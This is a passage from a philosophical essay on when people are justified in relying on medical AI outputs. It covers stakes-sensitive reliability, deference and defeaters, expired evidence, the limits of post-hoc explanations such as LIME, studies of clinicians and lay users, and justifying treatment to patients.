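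Schmidt and Blatt conclude that an AI process must produce true beliefs at a higher rate to count as reliable when its mistakes would do more harm. They add that the required rate may have to differ between false alarms and misses, and between social groups. They also conclude that people who assess the process must consider the stakes, and that they owe themselves and others a more elaborate case for relying on it when the stakes are high.

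A more formal argument uses a principle from Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, which Weatherson quotes in *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?* They hold that a person is justified in believing something only if it is rational for him to have the preferences he would have if it were true. If the mole is benign, the patient should prefer to go home, but that preference isn't rational when his threshold is 0.5% and the risk is 0.58%. So he isn't justified in believing the mole is benign, though another patient with the same verdict and a 1% threshold may well be.

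Many philosophers find this hard to accept. Kim's (2017) survey, *Pragmatic encroachment in epistemology*, describes the orthodox view as purist, meaning that practical concerns don't affect whether a belief is justified. A purist would say that both men should be 99.4% confident that their moles are benign. One of them has more to lose from a missed cancer, which is a reason for him to act differently but isn't evidence about his mole. Similarly, the man at the bank may know that it will be open and still be irresponsible if he doesn't check. Boyd, in *Pragmatic encroachment and epistemically responsible action*, argues that a standard argument for encroachment confuses these two kinds of judgment.

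Purists still have to explain how knowledge is connected to action. One proposal is that the man's knowledge gives him a reason to drive home, but the stakes defeat that reason. *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?* concludes that neither this proposal nor a related one blocks the argument for encroachment. *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment* (Quanbeck and Worsnip, 2025) takes the middle position that practical factors can shift a threshold for belief without changing what is epistemically justified.

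The dispute affects what anyone can tell the patient about the team, but not whether he should have the biopsy. If Schmidt and Blatt are right, nobody can call the team reliable without saying for which decisions. On the purist view, a single report of the team's error rates can serve everyone, and each reader can apply his own threshold. This is more useful to third parties, because their values of B and C differ so much. Schmidt and Blatt are still right that a certificate with only the word "reliable" on it hides a choice about which errors are tolerable.

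Letting the stakes change the prediction itself would be worse. COMPAS is a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) suggests that it should take account of possible discrimination and the consequences for sentencing when it generates a score, and that this might make the scores less biased and more accurate. The stakes are a good reason to demand better evidence before using a score, or to set a high bar for the label "high risk". But if they changed a defendant's score from 40% to 30%, a judge could no longer tell how likely the defendant was to reoffend, and might take the same stakes into account again when sentencing.

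High stakes don't always call for more certainty. If B and C both become ten times larger, C/(B + C) stays the same. The police officer whose robot maps radiation in a suspected bomb laboratory could die if the map wrongly shows a room as safe, so she should be very sure it is right before going in. But if somebody is bleeding to death inside, wrongly staying out is also deadly, so she should accept a greater risk that the map is wrong. Higher stakes on both sides do make further checks more worthwhile, if there is time for them.

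### Confidence in the system

The 0.58% assumes that the team still performs as its record shows, and the patient may doubt that. Ferrario offers an account of when such confidence is justified. It deals with credences, or degrees of confidence from 0 to 1, that an AI system is trustworthy. He defines trustworthiness more broadly than accuracy, as a combination of measurable properties, such as fairness and security, that the designers have undertaken to maintain. The designers also set a minimum level for this combination.

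Suppose a manufacturer installs copies of a program in many hospitals. All meet the minimum at first, but patients, treatments and equipment change, and after two years each copy has an 80% chance of still meeting it. A doctor's credence that her hospital's copy still meets the minimum is *vindicated* if it equals this objective probability, so a credence of 0.8 would be vindicated even if she had guessed. Her credence is *justified* if and only if she reached it by a reliable method of assessing the system, meaning one that tends to produce credences close to the objective probabilities. Close means within ε, so if ε is 0.05, any credence from 0.75 to 0.85 is close enough.

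Ferrario also proposes a way to measure how reliable an assessment process is. One version scores each credence as 1 minus its distance from the objective probability, averages the scores and divides by 1 + ε. This measure can conflict with his definition. Suppose ε is 0.05 and ten doctors at one hospital all miss the objective probability by 0.06. None of their credences is within ε of it, but the group scores 0.94/1.05, or about 0.90. At another hospital, nine doctors get it exactly right and the tenth is wrong by 0.8. That group scores only 0.92/1.05, or about 0.88, even though nine of its ten credences are close enough. A manager who wants to know how often her doctors' confidence is about right should count how many of their credences are within ε of the objective probability.

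A patient's confidence in the program is different from his confidence that his mole is benign, though the first affects the second. Suppose that if the program has deteriorated, the team catches only 30 of the first clinic's 50 cancers. Of the 875 moles then judged "benign", 20 would be cancers, a risk of 2.3%. A patient who is 90% confident that the program still works as it did should put his risk at 0.9 × 0.58% + 0.1 × 2.3%, or about 0.75%. If he is only 70% confident, his risk is about 1.1%. With a threshold of 1%, he can go home only if he is at least about 75% confident in the program.

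The objective probability is hard to find, and Ferrario admits that it is generally unknown. He suggests that researchers estimate it from a system's history, including its malfunctions, retraining and test results. They could then give people different amounts of this history for systems that stay stable, decline slowly or decline quickly, and see whose confidence follows the real changes. Such experiments would show which documents help a patient or a manager notice a decline and which only reassure them.

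### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

The patient may also know things that bear on the verdict, such as that his mole has grown since last year. Philosophers disagree about what people should do with their own reasons once a better judge has reached a verdict. Linda Zagzebski defends preemptionism for human authorities, the view that the authority's judgment should replace those reasons. Lange rejects the same view for AI systems that are demonstrably more reliable than their users.

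The main argument for replacing your judgment with an authority's is based on track records. If the authority is right more often than you are, any compromise between your judgment and the authority's will be wrong more often than the authority's alone. But this argument assumes that you can't tell when the authority is wrong. In a team that achieves complementarity, the clinician can tell often enough to make fewer mistakes than the program would alone.

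Lange argues that the standard objections to preemptionism become stronger when the authority is an AI system. An authority may not have considered everything a layperson knows, and users impressed by an AI system's success may wrongly assume it has. People can also become trapped in a community that trusts the wrong authorities. A human authority may hesitate or contradict herself, which gives people a chance to notice that their trust is misplaced, but Lange thinks AI systems lack such clear signs of failure. And a doctor who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained output no longer has any medical reasons for her diagnosis.

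On his own view, which adds the output to the user's other reasons, users should withhold or reconsider their deference under any of four conditions:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is systematically biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

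Under Lange's rule, users should defer unless one of his conditions holds. This makes the rule closer to preemptionism than his description suggests, since the user's own reasons ordinarily have no effect on the answer. The rule also leaves open how much weight those reasons should get once a condition holds.

In simple cases, a patient can use probability to combine the team's verdict with what he knows about his mole. At the first clinic, the team says "benign" about 10% of malignant moles and 90% of harmless ones, so this verdict divides the odds of cancer by nine. In the earlier example, 30% of growing moles were malignant, so the odds for a growing mole fall from 3 to 7 to 1 to 21, a risk of about 4.5%. With a 1% threshold, a patient who takes both the growth and the verdict into account has a biopsy. If he relied on the verdict alone, he would use the 0.58% figure and go home without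 one. But if the dermatologist had already allowed for the growth, the patient would be counting it twice, so he should ask whether she knew about it.

Trials of clinicians using AI pose a problem for Lange's position. In most of them, the AI alone scored higher than doctors who were free to weigh its advice, so replacing their judgment with its output would have improved the average result. Lange could answer that few current systems qualify as authorities on his account, and that his rule lets users depart from the output only for specific reasons. He also argues that weighing the advice maintains the skills doctors need to notice when a system goes wrong. A trial could test his rule by telling one group of doctors to overrule the AI only under the four conditions and letting another group decide for themselves when to overrule it.

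Lange's conditions are defeaters, meaning new information that removes or weakens a ground for accepting an output. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the output is false, such as a pathologist's report of cancer. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence for the output, such as news that a smear on the camera lens blurred the photographs. If the smear leaves the verdict worthless, the patient's risk returns to 5%, as it was before anyone looked at the mole. That is ten times the stricter patient's threshold, so he needs at least a new examination. People can easily treat an undercutting defeater too lightly, since a smear on a lens is not a sign of cancer.

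### Evidence that has expired

A ground for accepting a decision can also disappear without anyone making a mistake. Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, describe an AI agent that helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. That record is still in the agent's context (the material it works from) and is still true of the old draft, but it no longer justifies submitting the application.

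Alglave and Cousot turn this into a formal rule. Before the agent may mark a draft as ready, it needs evidence that the picture is acceptable, that the form is complete and that Oma has confirmed the draft. Each piece of evidence is current only if no later recorded event has invalidated it. In their example, the agent may mark the first draft as ready, but after the edit a safeguard prevents it from marking the new draft as ready because the evidence about the form is stale. The safeguard also blocks an error unrelated to timing. Given the same information, a neural network in the example can report that either the first or the second draft is ready, and the safeguard rejects the report about the second draft because no accepted source supports it.

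The example is a mathematical model, not a test of a working passport service, and the people who build an application must decide which events invalidate which evidence. Still, it suggests that clinics would benefit from recording exactly what each piece of evidence covers. An audit might cover version 2 of the program, used with a certain camera by three named dermatologists on patients referred by their family doctors. If the manufacturer installs version 3, the audit is still accurate, but only about version 2.

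An event can invalidate one claim without affecting others. If the first clinic starts offering free checks to anyone who walks in, the 99.4% figure for "benign" verdicts goes out of date, but the team may still catch nine cancers in ten. A new camera could change both figures. If the manufacturer changes only the colour of the buttons, the old results probably still hold. But a change to the screen could matter if it shows the program's output before the dermatologist has formed her own opinion.

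Ferrario and colleagues warn that software updates, changes in the patients and learning by the staff can quickly weaken the historical basis for accepting a team's outputs. They want institutions to specify in advance which events require a new validation. Learning may improve the team, in which case the old record would understate how good the team is. Patients with low thresholds might then have biopsies they don't need.

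An old audit may keep some of its value, which the passport rule doesn't allow for. A check of the wrong draft is no basis for submitting the new one, but version 3 of a program may differ only slightly from version 2. The patient can account for the update by lowering his confidence in the program. If he was 90% confident that it worked as its record shows, and an untested update reduces this to 60%, his estimated risk rises from about 0.75% to 1.3%. If his threshold is 1%, he should no longer accept "benign" as a reason to go home, even though nobody has found anything wrong with the new version.

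This depends on someone recording the change. Under Alglave and Cousot's definition, evidence remains current until a recorded event invalidates it, so the old check would still look valid after an unrecorded edit. Similarly, if the clinic discovers in June that the program was faulty in March, the patient has good reason to go back, but he will go on accepting the March verdict unless the clinic tells him.

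## What explanations add

The patient would depend less on the clinic to tell him about a fault if he, or at least his dermatologist, could see how the program produced its result. Researchers in explainable AI try to make this possible. They use "explanation" to mean an account of how a system arrived at an output, or of which inputs influenced it.

### Knowing how a verdict came about

Some people think that nobody is justified in accepting an AI output without an account of the reasoning behind it. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes this view, as it applies to clinicians, as the "justification problem". The view has some appeal, because "I'm usually right" would be an odd answer if a dermatologist asked a colleague why they thought a mole was malignant.

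But as Durán argued about the face classifier, knowing how a system works is not enough to justify believing its outputs. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, imagines a program that approves a loan if the applicant earns more than €5,000 a month, or earns more than €3,000 and has no debt, and otherwise rejects it. Anyone can trace its decisions, but only evidence about borrowers could show whether the rejected applicants would have failed to repay.

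Reliabilists also deny that such knowledge is necessary, though Durán and Jongsma's 2021 paper is inconsistent on this. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, point out that the paper describes transparency both as not always necessary and as necessary but not sufficient. They think the first claim fits reliabilism better.

On a more modest view, an explanation can connect an output to things people already know. If the dermatologist learns that the program reacted to a mole's irregular border, and she knows that melanomas often have one, she has a reason for the diagnosis that doesn't depend on the program's record. This works only if the program did react to the border. Nobody can check that by retracing a typical image classifier's calculations, so engineers use other methods.

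### How LIME explains one verdict

Post-hoc methods add an explanation after the program has produced its output, using a second algorithm. A popular one is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, classes it as surrogate modelling, in which a second model approximates the opaque one. "Local" means that it explains one output, not the program's behaviour in general. For a photograph of a mole, LIME works roughly like this:

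1. It divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels.
2. It makes many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. It runs the program on every copy and records the score for "malignant".
4. It gives more weight to copies that look more like the original.
5. It fits a simple formula that predicts the scores from which patches are visible.
6. It displays the patches that count most in the formula.

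The formula is usually a weighted sum. If f(z) is the program's score for copy z, g(z) is the formula's prediction and π(z) is the copy's weight, LIME looks for the formula with the smallest total error

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]²,

while limiting how many patches the formula may use.

Suppose a photograph has only three patches: the mole, a ruler beside it and plain skin. The program scores it 0.90. Greying out the skin changes nothing, and each greyed-out patch halves a copy's weight. With the skin visible, the results might be:

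| Visible besides the skin | Weight | Program's score | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mole and ruler | 1 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Mole only | 1/2 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Ruler only | 1/2 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 0.10 | −0.12 |

The formula starts at −0.12 and adds 0.53 if the mole is visible and 0.43 if the ruler is. On the screen, the mole would be brightest and the ruler almost as bright. This is useful because the dermatologist can see that the ruler mattered and knows that it shouldn't have.

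But the formula is a weighted sum, so it can't show that the program gave a high score only when both were visible. Removing the ruler lowers the real score by 0.60, while the formula predicts a drop of 0.43. With both gone, the formula predicts a negative score, which is impossible. The figures also depend on how the engineers set up LIME. If every copy had counted equally, the ruler would have added only 0.35.

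A real photograph with 50 patches has about a quadrillion possible copies, so LIME tests a random sample of them, and two runs may highlight different patches. The highlighting also doesn't show whether the mole's colour, border or size raised the score. Even a perfect explanation of why the program called a mole malignant would explain only the score, and the program could still be wrong.

Other post-hoc methods have similar limits. SHAP takes the difference between the output for one case and the average output, and divides it among the input features. Saliency maps colour the pixels that most influenced a neural network.

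### Confidence, faults and monitoring

An explanation might raise a third party's confidence in a particular output, reveal that the system is faulty, or justify less monitoring by the people who rely on it. The dermatologist might be more confident if a heat map is centred on the mole, but she should be suspicious if it is centred on the ruler.

Ferrario and Loi focus on monitoring because they understand trust as relying on something with little or no checking. On their account, explanations foster trust in AI if and only if they justify the belief that it is trustworthy and that belief leads people to monitor it less. They argue that neither condition holds for a physician who uses an AI system, because the evidence of its reliability comes from tests rather than explanations, and a physician who studies a heat map for every patient is monitoring the system more closely.

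Ferrario and Loi think explanations could do more for the patient, who relies on the physician and the AI together. In their example, a dermatologist disagrees with a program that is more accurate on average than doctors with his experience. He sees on a heat map that the pixels that most influenced the program are far from the lesion, decides they are probably irrelevant, and follows his own judgment. If explanations often help doctors in this way, they make the team more reliable, and the patient has less need to check the team's verdicts because the doctor is checking the program. This resolves what Ferrario and Loi call an apparent paradox, that the public can trust AI only if it can trust the users of AI not to trust the AI fully.

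They also suggest that explanations can substitute for evidence about a team's reliability, since large tests of individual physicians working with AI hardly exist and clinics would be unlikely to show patients the results. This is less convincing. Ferrario and Loi themselves say that nobody should consider an explainable program with a few successful tests more reliable than an opaque one with many more. The same standard should apply to teams. Patients can treat explanations as a sign of a reliable team only if experiments show that teams with explanations make fewer mistakes.

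### Robbins's case against explanations

Robbins argues that post-hoc explanations have no ethical value, because they don't give anyone more control over a decision. He distinguishes outputs that people can verify from outputs they can't. If a program labels a mole malignant, a doctor will do a biopsy, and after that it hardly matters which edge pattern led to the classification. But if a program picks a candidate as the best for a job, nobody can verify the choice, because the new employee may do well even if another candidate would have done better.

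People who evaluate such a choice need to know the reasons for it, and Robbins thinks post-hoc methods can't supply them. He compares using these methods to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without speaking to its members. A program with no data on race could also rely on a combination of address and other details that nobody recognises as a proxy for race.

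The biopsy argument works for a "malignant" verdict but not for a "benign" one, because doctors usually don't do a biopsy after a "benign" verdict. In many places they cannot easily verify a "malignant" verdict either. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* (2026) points out that confirmatory tests are often limited in low- and middle-income countries, and concludes that explanations are critical there. But a shortage of tests shows only that doctors need some other check, not that an explanation is a good one.

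Robbins also compares explanations to translations from a language that nobody can read. Machine learning finds patterns that people can't put into words, so, Robbins argues, nobody can tell how well an explanation captures them. But people can test a translation without knowing the language. Someone who is told that the sign on a German door means "pull" can try pulling the door. Similarly, engineers can remove the ruler from the photographs and see whether the scores fall. Such a test can expose a bad explanation, though it can't show that an explanation is complete.

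He does grant that explanations can suggest hypotheses. If an accurate classifier seemed to rely on a feature that nobody had connected with skin cancer, researchers could investigate the possible link. The explanation wouldn't have to describe the program accurately, because they would test the hypothesis separately.

### Can an approximation still help?

Other critics think explanations can do harm. Hatherley and colleagues review these critics' evidence, including a 2018 study in which post-hoc methods gave reassuring explanations of untrained models. In a 2019 study, explanations with no real content produced about as much trust as genuine ones. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations must be partly wrong, since an explanation that matched the original model completely would make the original unnecessary.

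Even a correct explanation can mislead. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that tells a rejected applicant she would have got the loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller request. The lender doesn't mention that she would also have got it if she were a man. Both statements are true of the lender's program, so checking the explanation for accuracy would not reveal the discrimination.

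Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations are approximations but think they are still useful. Human experts also give explanations that don't match the processes that led to their judgments, and people rely on them anyway. An approximation can help a doctor predict how the output would change with different inputs. It can also form part of her case for a decision, along with information about how the system was built and tested. Developers can reduce the risk of overreliance, for instance by making users record their own judgment before they see the AI's.

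The best evidence in "Justificatory AI" that explanations help is a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. Those who saw saliency maps alongside the AI's predictions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the predictions. They were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, which is what an explanation should help people do.

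The comparison with human experts is weaker, for a reason Hatherley and colleagues mention in a footnote. A manager might reject a proposal because it would change his role, but say there is no budget for it. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject it, but he would still say no if someone found the money. An unfaithful explanation of a program's output can mislead in the same way. If a heat map wrongly attributes a correct verdict to the mole's border, the dermatologist may make the right decision today and then expect the program to be right about the next mole with a similar border.

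### Koskinen and Peters on public reasons

Philosophers of science disagree about whether explanations can give a research community reasons to accept an opaque system's outputs. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that scientists who depend on one another need trust, which is possible only between people who can answer for what they do. On this account, nobody can properly answer for an AI system's classifications if it is impossible to know how the system makes them. Peters objected that this argument relies on internalist assumptions, and the two exchanged replies in 2024.

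Koskinen requires that someone be able to describe, on request, the basis of a classification and explain the criteria for individual cases. She holds that explainable AI doesn't meet this requirement. In her view, it provides no justificatory reasons and doesn't let researchers check, even in theory, whether a system's classifications are morally and socially acceptable.

Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, gives the example of a neuroradiologist who makes a preliminary diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. She points to amyloid plaques in a particular region and says that she trained on thousands of scans and that her previous classifications have been highly accurate. These are strong reasons to trust her diagnosis even though human brains are opaque too, so trust can't require full access to the reasoning behind a diagnosis. Peters concludes that an opaque system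 with a good explanation method could in principle offer the same kinds of reasons: highlighted features, details of its training and a record of its accuracy.

The highlighted features must be the ones that influenced the output, and Peters lists six ways for developers to check this. For example, they can mask the features and see whether performance drops, change them and watch the output, or add noise and see whether the explanation stays the same. They can also compare LIME's explanations with those of other methods. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than a successful masking test, since the methods may share a flaw.

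Peters is right that Koskinen can't demand complete access to the reasoning. But two of the neuroradiologist's three reasons are her training and track record, which people can have evidence of without any explanation. The plaques are the third reason only because doctors already know they are associated with Alzheimer's. If a program highlighted a region with no known connection to the disease, the highlighting could be perfectly faithful and still give nobody a reason to accept the diagnosis. Explanations can therefore provide public reasons when they are faithful and identify features that other people can recognise as relevant.

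Koskinen's point about answering for a classification also still holds to some extent, because a colleague can question the neuroradiologist but not a heat map. Peters replies that developers can take responsibility because they choose the training data, test the system and retrain it, and that responsibility and trust come in degrees. That reply is reasonable for other scientists, who can question the developers and understand their answers, but a patient can seldom do either.

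### Do clinicians catch more mistakes?

According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), almost all types of explanation affect how much weight clinicians give AI advice, but they don't necessarily help clinicians tell correct advice from incorrect. Recent experiments mostly fit this claim, including one that at first seems not to.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2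 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

The researchers also recorded how often radiologists followed the AI's first diagnosis. The ranges reflect whether the accompanying explanation was correct:

| | Bare diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's first diagnosis was correct | 75% | 65% | 80% |
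| Radiologists followed a correct diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors. It did help compared with the list, because radiologists who saw the list followed most of the wrong diagnoses. But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a bare diagnosis. These two groups differed more in how often they followed correct diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when it was faulty (94%) than when it was sound (91%), which suggests that many were not checking it closely.

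GPT-4 was also right about one more case in 20 when it wrote out its reasoning, which could account for several of the 7.2 points. Written reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical model adjusted for such differences. But when the researchers used only cases in which the AI's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant effect, though they had fewer cases to analyse.

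Other experiments found little or no benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and saliency maps. The increase from adding saliency maps was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

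In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants answered after seeing an AI prediction and again after seeing an explanation. When the prediction was wrong, they answered correctly in 33 of 98 trials both times. When the prediction was correct, their correct answers fell from 70 to 67 of 108 trials. The experiment is too small to rule out a modest benefit from explanations, but it showed no sign of one when the prediction was wrong, which is when it would have mattered most.

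A systematic fault in the program is a harder test of explanations. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure, some of them with a deliberately biased AI and explanations of its outputs. Those clinicians' accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The drop is the combined effect of the AI and the explanations, so it doesn't show that the explanations reduced accuracy.

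The clinicians had a difficult task because one strange heat map could be a fluke. If a ruler lit up in 300 of 1,000 heat maps, there would clearly be a problem, but only someone who looked at all of them would know. Developers and managers can do this more easily than a doctor with one patient in front of her. Peters describes developers who use SHAP to find features with little influence on the output, remove or change them, retrain the program and check again. Ferrario and Loi agree that explanations can help with such repairs, but point out that developers must then run new tests to see whether the program has improved. Developers can also miss faults. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found that post-hoc explanations may not reveal when a program relies on spurious correlations.

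### Does lay acceptance follow accuracy?

Patients have less medical knowledge than clinicians to check an explanation against. In *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people* (2026), Xu and colleagues tested nearly 800 people, including primary care physicians. DHInsights reports that participants saw either an AI prediction alone or one with help such as text written by a language model or pictures of similar skin conditions.

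The texts had the largest effect on lay people. They raised accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1% when it was wrong, according to a summary by the company OwnYourAI. Xu calls the texts a "double-edged sword" in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that lay people also found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. Such explanations contain little that could turn out to be false.

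If the two figures are percentage points, lay people would benefit on average from any program that is right more than about 61% of the time (21.1 divided by 34.5). With a program that is right 90% of the time, their accuracy would rise by about ten points. So lay people can do well by believing a good program's explanations, but only because the program is usually right, since the explanations don't help them notice when it is wrong.

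Wrong predictions, by contrast, had little effect on the physicians' decisions. The texts did not make the physicians significantly more accurate either, but did make their confidence match their accuracy more closely. This is some of the best evidence that an explanation can raise confidence where it is warranted, though it comes from people with medical training.

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) looked at whether lay people's confidence in a program follows its performance over several cases. They showed 15 AI verdicts on moles to 418 people in the UK. Each verdict came with a malignancy score, a score for how familiar the image was to the program, and a saliency map. Before starting, some participants saw examples of confident predictions, some saw unconfident ones and some saw both. One group also learned that a slight rotation or blur could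 change a prediction completely. The participants then rated each verdict from 0 to 100, and those who best estimated the program's accuracy could win a small bonus.

The examples made little difference. Only the warning about rotation and blur affected how well the ratings matched the program's performance, and its effect varied with the measure. Participants didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases. Because everyone saw the same kind of panel, the experiment can't show what the saliency map contributed. But people can evidently see such a map and still not learn how far to trust a program.

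Ventura and colleagues also found that the set of 15 cases explained about 30% of the variation in calibration, and suggest that participants noticed differences in quality between the sets. But the set would affect calibration even if nobody noticed a difference. Someone who always answered 70 would be 10 points off if the program was right in 12 of the 15 cases, and about 17 points off if it was right in 8. The sets explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves, which better indicates how much participants noticed.

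Earlier research often measured only trust. In *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence—Driven Symptom Checker* (2021), Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues showed 750 people a video of a chatbot that diagnosed either migraine or temporal arteritis, a less familiar disease. The type of explanation made no significant difference to trust for migraine, and at most a marginal one for temporal arteritis. Such results can help a company choose a convincing explanation, but they don't show whether people had good reason to trust the chatbot.

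A plain warning may help people more than an explanation of how the program reached its verdict. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) adds to the evidence from the result about rotation and blur. It reports three experiments in which participants classified fictitious tissue samples with a biased AI. As its title indicates, warnings made participants less likely to adopt the AI's bias.

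### Accuracy or an explanation

Most people say they want explanations. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2024), a review of interviews and similar studies, found that people considered explainability crucial, particularly when an AI result differed from a clinician's judgment. Some clinicians disagreed, and one said, "We work in a complete black box; they don't question us". But such interviews don't show how much accuracy anyone would give up for an explanation.

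Two older studies asked people to choose between accuracy and explanations. Van der Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, held two five-day citizens' juries in the UK with 18 members each. The jurors preferred accuracy in the two medical scenarios, but valued explanations at least as highly as accuracy in the two non-medical ones. Nussberger and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 participants. People considered explanations more important when the stakes were high, but that was also when they put accuracy first if they couldn't have both.

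The people in these studies were members of the public facing hypothetical choices, so patients with a suspicious mole might answer differently. Patients also may not have to choose between accuracy and an explanation. Adding LIME to a classifier doesn't change its outputs, so the program alone is as accurate as before. The choice arises when a hospital considers replacing an opaque program with a less accurate one that people can follow step by step. The patient would then give up some accuracy for an explanation that his doctor might be able to use but he may not.

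### What people can stop checking

None of the experiments described here gives patients or managers reason to monitor a system less because it explains its outputs. In practice, explanations can encourage more checking. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) follows the development of a system that predicts infants' risk of cerebral palsy. A member of the team was surprised that clinicians did not demand detailed explanations. The clinicians felt responsible for whether the predictions were correct. They compared the system's assessment with their own, using a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second window. For one infant, the system predicted a risk of 76%, but the clinicians concluded that the risk was low.

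Explanations are best supported as a way to reveal faults, although the evidence is mixed and the benefit depends on who receives them. They can help developers who examine many cases and test what they find, and sometimes experts who can tell that a highlighted feature is irrelevant. Explanations also raise confidence, but they raise lay people's confidence whether or not the output is correct. So a patient shouldn't be reassured just because the heat map on the dermatologist's screen is centred on his mole. But if it is centred on a ruler in the image, he has good reason to ask her what she would have concluded without the program.

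## Reasons owed to the person affected

A patient can have very good reason to believe a prediction and still have good reason to refuse the treatment based on it. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, describe Alice, who has advanced cancer and a few months to live, and hopes to see her granddaughter born in about six months. Her doctor, Bob, would choose chemotherapy, but an AI program recommends palliative care, which makes patients comfortable without trying to prolong their lives. Bob can't tell Alice why the program recommends this, but he follows its recommendation because studies have shown that doing so leads to better results on average than relying on doctors' own judgment.

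Muralidharan and colleagues are willing to assume that the program is right about the medical facts. They object that nobody has shown Alice how the recommendation fits what she cares about. They argue that a treatment decision must be justifiable to the patient, which means that it must fit her values and priorities better than the other options do, and that she must be able to see why.

### What the program leaves out

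Bob's program is designed to maximise quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which weight each period of life by its quality, from 0 for a state no better than death to 1 for full health. Suppose Alice would live three months at 0.8 with palliative care and nine months at 0.25 with chemotherapy. Palliative care gives her 2.4 quality-adjusted months and chemotherapy 2.25, so recommending palliative care is correct by the program's standard. But the calculation gives no extra weight to the month of the birth, which is Alice's reason to go through the other months. She can accept every figure and still choose chemotherapy. Another patient, Hal, who has settled his affairs and has no such event ahead, could sensibly choose palliative care on the same figures.

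"Justification" has a wider meaning here than it has for reliabilists. Epistemic justification concerns whether Alice has good grounds for believing that chemotherapy would give her nine months. Normative justification concerns whether chemotherapy is the right choice given her values. Interpersonal justification means giving her an account of why it is the right choice, which may only connect facts and values she already has. Writers don't always distinguish these. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* holds that justification, rather than explanation, matters most to patients, but its examples are aspirin and statins, which doctors can justify using because clinical trials show that they work. Those are epistemic grounds, and Alice could have such grounds for her beliefs about chemotherapy without knowing whether to choose it.

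Muralidharan and colleagues also think that good evidence that a treatment fits the patient's values would not be enough. A doctor who has known his patient for thirty years might pick the treatment that suits her best and tell her only to trust him. Even if he is right and she has good grounds for believing so, Muralidharan and colleagues find this authoritarian, because he has made a decision about her body that was hers to make. The case is convincing as long as she never asked him to decide for her. Some patients do ask, and a doctor who then insisted on going through every reason with them would also be overriding their wishes.

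### Justifiable AI

One remedy would be to tell the program what Alice wants. In 2019 the ethicist Rosalind McDougall proposed "value-flexible" AI, which asks patients about their preferences and takes them into account. Muralidharan and colleagues doubt that a questionnaire can capture those preferences well enough. If it covered everything that might matter, hardly anyone would finish it, and a short one would miss things like a granddaughter's birth. Preferences can also change quickly. A patient who doesn't want six more months of suffering may reconsider when she learns that her daughter is pregnant.

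They propose a hypothetical system called Justifiable AI, in which a second program, based on a language model, writes one or more arguments for the first program's recommendation. These arguments make clear what a patient would have to value for the recommendation to be right. In Alice's case, it works like this:

1. The first program recommends palliative care, without knowing about the granddaughter.
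2. The second program writes that chemotherapy would extend her life by only six months and would moderately reduce its quality.
3. Bob checks this against the facts of her case and what doctors know about the treatment.
4. Alice replies that she would put up with moderate discomfort to be at the birth.
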